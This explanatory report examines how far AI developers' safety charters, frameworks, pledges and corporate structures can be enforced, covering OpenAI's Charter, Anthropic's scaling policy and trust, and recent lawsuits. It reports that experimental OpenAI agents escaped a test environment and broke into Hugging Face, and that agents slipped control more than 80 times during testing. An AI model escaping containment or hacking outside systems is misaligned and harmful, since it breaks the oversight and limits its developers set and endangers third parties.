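# AI safety charters and legal liability: what holds frontier developers to account

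## What is a safety charter, and what does it mean to be liable?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety charter, in the broad sense, is any public document in which a developer states its mission or safety principles. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, or to obey a court order issued because of that harm. Developers write their own charters, while legislatures and courts determine liability. A charter becomes relevant to liability when someone sues a developer over a difference between its promises and its conduct.

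OpenAI's 2018 Charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another's interests ahead of one's own, as a trustee must. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company "misled and endangered the public" by assuring people that its safeguards were sound when they weren't. The case arose from an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes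 after the Hugging Face hack*. The state's allegation has not been proven, and whether the Charter's sentence is legally binding is a separate question.

### Five kinds of document

Safety charters range from one vague sentence to dozens of pages of procedure. The more specific the charter, the easier it is to tell when a company has broken it.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who checks it |
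| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission statement | Founders and board | The board, within limits that corporate and charity law set | Nobody, as a routine matter |
| Charter of principles | Senior executives | The company | Nobody, as a routine matter |
| Safety framework | The company's safety staff and leadership | The company | The board, and any outside reviewers the company lets in |
| Pledge to a government | Officials and companies together | The signatories together, though any company can walk away | Usually nobody with power to penalize |
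| Framework required by statute | The company | The company, on terms the law sets | A regulator or attorney general |

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI (2026) put the same mission at the top of its public policy agenda in June. It's hard to think of a product launch that would plainly violate this mission.

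The rest of the Charter contains one promise specific enough to break. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI judges which rival qualifies, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, published a newer set of five principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) focuses on who will hold power in a world with advanced AI, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets it as a shift away from AGI and toward that question. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had two sets of principles at once.

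A safety framework, by contrast, is a plan for testing models for severe risks and applying the safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. When a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also promises such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

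Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. That is a good reason to update a technical plan, but the company was also free to edit its strictest rule just as the rule began to apply.

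Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and the changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The current policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also describes some of its own targets as "not hard commitments".

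The checks on these frameworks are growing, mostly at the developers' own invitation. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the Trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must also give approval when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Outsiders with that kind of access can find out a lot, but they have no power to impose fines.

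Pledges to governments are hard to place in the sequence. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have their models tested internally and externally before release. A company can't quietly reword such a pledge, because the government has its own copy, but it can ignore the pledge, which itself carries no penalty.

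The newest kind of document is required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI still writes the plan, and its legal department runs the process for changing it. Material changes go to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI also promises to reassess the whole document at least once a year.

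This statutory framework doesn't replace the voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 documents separate from its scaling policy. Anyone quoting a developer's safety promise therefore has to check which document it comes from, because similar promises from the same company can have quite different legal status.

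### Who can sue, and for what

Nearly all the law in question is civil law, in which one side, the plaintiff, asks a court to make the other side, the defendant, pay money or behave differently. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant committed a crime.

Four kinds of plaintiff matter for frontier developers. A victim can sue over an injury, even if someone else used a model to inflict it. A customer can sue over a product that failed, like the business owner in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. A shareholder can sue if a company's false statements about safety inflated its share price. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, often without waiting for someone to be hurt. According to Boone's report for the Associated Press, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before California filed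 its case about the Hugging Face attack.

The most common claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It has four elements, and a suit from April 2026 shows how they apply to an AI company. The plaintiff, called Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says that when she reported him, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account.

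- *Duty.* The defendant must owe the plaintiff reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that it owes none to a person whom one of its users harms.
- *Breach.* The defendant must fall short of that care. Leaving the account open after a serious warning is the obvious candidate.
- *Causation.* The failure must bring about the harm. Would the man have stalked Doe anyway?
- *Damage.* The plaintiff must suffer a loss that the law recognizes, such as an injury or the cost of moving house.

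A plaintiff who can't establish all four loses.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. If a court extended it to experiments with models that can hack, a developer would owe compensation for a resulting break-in even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

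Product liability makes sellers answer for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A chatbot built to agree with its users might have a design defect if it reliably encourages people in a mental health crisis. Sellers often face strict liability for such defects, but lawyers tend to plead negligence as well. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

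AI fits this body of law imperfectly. The law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or "active advisors or participants". Feldman also expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product. For example, making a chatbot refuse every legal question would prevent bad legal advice, but it would also make the chatbot useless to the people it now helps with those questions.

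Public nuisance, an older idea, is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The textbook cases are blocked roads and polluted rivers. California's version is that testing dangerous agents behind weak barriers endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

Finally, consumer-protection statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, so of all these branches of law, they apply most directly to what a company says about itself. Florida's attorney general relies on one such statute in alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

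Plaintiffs rarely rely on just one legal theory. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims in that case: four under consumer-protection law, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation, and one for public nuisance. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service and dismisses the product liability claims, Florida will still have the other eight.

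### What a court can order

Damages are money paid to the plaintiff to make up for the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct and deter more of it.

Civil penalties go to the state, and a statute sets their size regardless of what the victims lost. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. A thousand violations would cost at most $10 million, but if each of a million users counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion.

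An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A defendant who disobeys is in contempt of court, which can lead to further fines or jail. An order to abate a nuisance works similarly. Courts can also make a company hand over the profits it earned from unlawful conduct, a remedy called disgorgement. California is seeking penalties, changed practices and surrendered profits from OpenAI, and the title of its complaint doesn't mention damages.

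### Explaining, paying and stopping

People who call for AI companies to be "accountable" can mean at least three things, and a company can face one without the others.

The mildest form of accountability is having to explain oneself. Companies do some of this voluntarily in safety frameworks and risk reports, but there they choose the questions. A subpoena, a legal demand for information, lets somebody else choose them. California served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state later complained that it got little back beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's work since the incident "extensive and transparent". California also says OpenAI admitted to its investigators that it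 had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that's right, the state learned something important through compulsory questioning.

Most people take "liability" to mean having to pay. Payment compensates victims, which explanations don't. Whether it also changes a company's behavior depends on the amount, because a rich enough company can pay and carry on as before.

Having to stop is the most drastic of the three. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Only a court could have turned that demand into an order. OpenAI did halt some work that month, but it did so voluntarily and could decide when to resume.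 Axios reported that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that training on hold.

Safety charters could strengthen or weaken these forms of accountability. The public can cite a published promise, and a court may use it as a standard for what a careful developer does. But legislators could also take it as a reason not to act, and a defendant could use it to look careful. If promises keep appearing as evidence in lawsuits, company lawyers will have good reason to advise making fewer of them.

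The other question is whether legal consequences change what developers do. This is hard to answer because companies also respond to customers, embarrassment and fear of their own models. For example, OpenAI tightened its safety practices in August 2026, just after a very public breach and when state officials were already asking questions. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

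## Can anyone enforce a company's mission or charter?

To enforce a promise in court, a person needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Most of the people a frontier developer promises to benefit don't have it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's mission on the public's behalf because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, and no state official has the same power over its mission.

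### Charity law, corporate law and contract

Charity law offers the strongest route. It ties a charity's assets to the purpose for which people gave them. The beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so the state sues for them. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general legally represents them. California's attorney general also supervises charities, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. In general, a court hearing a charity case can block a transaction, remove directors, or make them restore misused assets.

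Corporate law offers a much weaker route. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public benefit. Delaware law, which governs both, requires directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects, but doesn't say how. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth and comply either way. A decision meets the requirement if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

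Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created its business arm, also shields directors without a conflict of interest from paying damages for getting the balance wrong. Directors must consider the interests of a user harmed by ChatGPT, but that user has no right to sue them for doing so badly.

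The last route is contract. A statement on a website usually isn't a contract with its readers, so anyone who wants to enforce a mission this way has to negotiate for the right. The best-known example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board with self-selecting independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. The directors' rights allowed them to go to court but did not stop the sales. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors and Unilever have faced each other in three legal proceedings, one of which was still going on in May 2026.

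Donors might also claim that a charity broke its promises to them. Courts have traditionally left most such complaints to attorneys general, unless the donor kept specific rights when making the gift. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have tested how far a donor can enforce such promises.

### What OpenAI's Charter promises

Besides the pledge to stop competing with a safer rival that nears AGI first, OpenAI commits in the Charter to:

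- avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power";
- minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit;
- do the research needed to make AGI safe, and push the rest of the field to adopt it;
- cooperate with other research and policy institutions.

But the Charter also says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company racing to release its next model could cite that line in its defense.

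For years the Charter's main legal use was to protect OpenAI against claims by investors. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Every investor received a warning, which Fried and Reiter reproduce, that the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". An investor who lost money because OpenAI followed the Charter would have had little basis for a complaint. But the warning gave nobody a right to sue if OpenAI ignored the Charter.

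### The board fires Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to use its control over the company. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's directors ran the for-profit subsidiary and apparently had no duty except to the mission. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the chair and the other remaining director, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the subsidiary, got only a few minutes' notice.

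Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably right legally, since Fried and Reiter find no duty in the 2019 structure that would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

But the employees could leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him. The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

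No court reversed the board's decision. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but most of the company's value lay in people who could work elsewhere. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors endangered investors and set back their own cause, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. They concede that the directors may have fired Altman for reasons other than safety. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) A board that had prepared its staff and explained its reasons might have done better, so I wouldn't treat this episode as proof that mission-based control can't work.

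### What California got in writing

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 they accepted a restructuring in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, now called OpenAI Group, and owns 26 percent of it.

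The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. These are the clauses that matter most for the mission:

| Clause | What it requires | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 7 | The nonprofit appoints the business's directors, and must approve any change to the mission or sale of material assets | Both |
| 4 | Publish the Charter | The business |
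| 5, 6 | Act for the mission, with loyalty and care | The nonprofit's directors |
| 8 | Consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The business's directors |
| 9–11 | Give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective approval right over safety matters, including power to halt a release | Both |
| 12 | Continue measures to reduce risks to teens and others | OpenAI as a whole |
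| 14 | Within a year, have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit |
| 17, 18 | Report publicly every year and meet regularly with the attorney general's office | Both |
| 19, 20 | Give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and pay for the state's expert review | The nonprofit |
| 24, 27 | Take disputes to San Francisco Superior Court; end the agreement only if both sides consent in writing | The nonprofit and the state |

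Clauses 8 to 11 contain the substantive safety duties. On safety and security issues, the business's directors must not consider profit. The committee can stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the business's board. By contrast, clause 12 requires OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks, which almost any measure would satisfy.

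OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation repeats the rule in clause 8 and adds that no director is liable for following it. This protects directors who delay a profitable model because they think it's dangerous, but it doesn't let the public sue directors who release one too early.

The memorandum leaves the Charter's legal status unclear. Clause 4 only requires the business to publish the Charter, but also describes it as the principles the business "will use" to carry out the mission. OpenAI could argue that keeping the page online is enough. The state could reply that OpenAI misrepresents its principles if it publishes them and then ignores them. The memorandum, which predates the five principles Altman published in April 2026, has no rule about editing the Charter. The nearest legal counterpart to the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity is clause 5, under which the nonprofit's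 directors owe duties to the mission and the public beneficiaries.

The memorandum sets no fine if OpenAI breaks these terms. The attorney general would have to ask the San Francisco court to order compliance. The formal parties are the state and the nonprofit, so the most direct claim would be that the nonprofit had failed to make its business comply. California also kept its other legal rights, and its agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate. The memorandum gives no one else the right to enforce it.

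Some of the protections are also weaker than they look. The 21 days' notice gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares that carry its control. A future attorney general could also agree to loosen the terms. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask for looser terms if its structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

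### Delaware's version, and the dispute over both

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained largely the same commitments after a review of more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the Charter commitment more strongly, saying the business will use the Charter's principles to execute the mission, which goes beyond publishing them. Its notice requirement is looser, covering "significant changes in corporate governance" but setting no number of days. Jennings announced no specific penalty for a breach, so Delaware's leverage also rests on its general power over charities.

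Critics think the restructuring weakened a duty that the states could already have enforced. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, although its failure hardly helps OpenAI's case. The critics' argument is stronger on everything other than safety. Previously the directors had a duty only to the mission, and profits above a cap went to the nonprofit. Now the cap is gone, and the business's directors may trade the mission off against profit on matters such as prices or who gets access to a model.

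Jennings says the deal "requires primacy for safety and security", and the two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from taking control away from the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter agree that control barely changed, but their concern is for investors, whom they think the nonprofit's directors can still greatly harm. Fried also told Gioino that OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement would make little difference, given the safety powers the states had required.

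On paper, the safety duty survived and became more precise, but enforcement is its weak point. At the start, every director of the business was also a director of the nonprofit. Apart from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the people who were supposed to check a launch were therefore the same people approving it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His claims included breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used charitable assets for something other than their purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept gains that weren't rightfully theirs.

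Musk wanted Altman off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars from defendants that included Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Reports of the sum range from $134 billion, in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), to $150 billion, in Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

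The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

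The American Bazaar lists the claims' cut-off dates as August 5, 2021, for the first count, August 5, 2022, for the second, and November 14, 2021, for the third. OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had happened before those dates. By then it had created its for-profit subsidiary and accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion investment.

The Decoder reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, or on what Musk could have won if it had. The case does show that a donor who waits until a charity's gradual drift from its mission is obvious may be too late to sue.

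Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he won on the deadline issue, more litigation over the claims themselves would probably follow.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it also wanted to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against that purpose. It therefore created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

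Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out who votes on what. The Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public investors can't outvote them on those matters. Employees vote on a few limited matters, and the company's strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Only one of the five classes of common stock was for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

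The public cannot enforce the Trust either. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve a goal instead of benefiting particular people. The company can enforce its terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. That essay mainly warns about another provision, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

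Fried regards this "kill switch" as the structure's main strength, because trustees who know investors can remove them won't go too far. The same feature is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the Trust to stop a dangerous but profitable project. The exact terms matter a lot, but the trust agreement isn't public, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* shortly before the filing. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust is meant to check are among those best able to overrule it.

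Going public did make one kind of lawsuit easier to bring. For listed companies, Delaware lowers the threshold for a suit over the balancing duty from 2 percent of the shares to $2 million of stock, if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 shares would have been enough. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could now buy enough stock to argue in court that Anthropic had neglected its public benefit. They would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made the same decision.

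## Have developers kept their published safety promises?

Because hardly anyone can enforce a developer's charter in court, a lot depends on whether companies keep their promises voluntarily. Developers have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or useful to them. They have tended to rewrite the most demanding ones before they applied, which makes outright breaches hard to find. A promise only tests a company when keeping it goes against the company's interests, so the most informative cases are the few in which a developer delayed or restricted a model because of its framework.

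### Scoring the White House pledges

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and nine more signed later. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for flaws. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

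| Company | Share of indicators met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored 53 percent on average, but scores varied widely by pledge. They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, though half of them got full marks only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

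Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits their company scores. By contrast, all 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they also advertise.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a firm with excellent security might reasonably keep quiet about it.

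The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers deliberately credited helpful steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them, so their scores can't show when a company keeps a promise in one product and breaks it in another.

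The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. Their results largely match a 2024 survey by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven companies directly and got answers from six. The scores are now almost two years old.

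At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies made another set of pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes safety frameworks as the core of those commitments. It's easy to see whether a company has published a framework but much harder to judge whether the company has kept to it, partly because the companies keep changing the text.

### "Safely" and the Charter

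The change that attracted most attention was the removal of the word "safely" from the mission OpenAI reports to the US tax authority. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change. In OpenAI's form for 2022, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

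Ebrahim's conclusion that OpenAI's board "has apparently abandoned its mission of safety" seems too strong. OpenAI had already used the new mission sentence in its 2018 Charter, so for years its mission included "safely" on its tax forms but not on its website. The safety duties that OpenAI accepted from California also matter more than that one word. It is harder to dismiss the deletion of OpenAI's claim to be unconstrained by financial return, because a company that was removing the cap on its investors' profits had an obvious reason to stop making that claim.

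Altman's April 2026 principles, which are democratization, empowerment, prosperity, resilience and adaptability, depart further from the Charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, reports that Altman left out both the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and the promise to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI first. Much of the new text recommends what governments and society should do, whereas in the Charter OpenAI wrote "we commit".

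OpenAI kept the old Charter online beside the new principles, so it hasn't formally withdrawn the promise to help a safer rival. Because OpenAI decides which rival qualifies, it can leave the promise up indefinitely without ever having to act on it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it made the change because safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable, and that the new version set stronger requirements for those safeguards.

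Fortune (2025) picked out three changes:

- OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.
- It would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.
- It moved the risk of AI being used for mass persuasion out of the framework and into its terms of service.

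The first change is smaller than it sounds, because "High" now describes what a model can do, and OpenAI still requires safeguards before deploying a model with that rating. The second change matters more because it makes OpenAI's strictest limit depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor, and the limit would be most useful when a competitor is being careless.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on a discussion forum, praises the new version for its clearer structure and for covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

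The framework's staffing was also in dispute when OpenAI announced its next rewrite in August 2026. In the first version, OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the day-to-day work of evaluating models, monitoring them and forecasting risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

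### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

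These are the revisions that matter most for that promise, from the company's own change history:

| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version, with the implied promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; moved full evaluations from every three months to every six |
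| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the list of insiders whom ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

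Version 3.4, from July, was still current on December 2.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to delay its models in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

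Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

On the text alone, Anthropic revised its promise to pause rather than broke it. It had always reserved the right to change the policy, and it said in February that the situation in which it alone would have to stop had "not yet arisen". But a promise to pause is mainly valuable when rivals don't pause, and Anthropic removed the promise for that case. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

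Private assurances also matter. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. This is one person's recollection, but if it's accurate, employees described the policy as much firmer than the written version, and people who relied on those assurances have good reason to feel that Anthropic broke its word.

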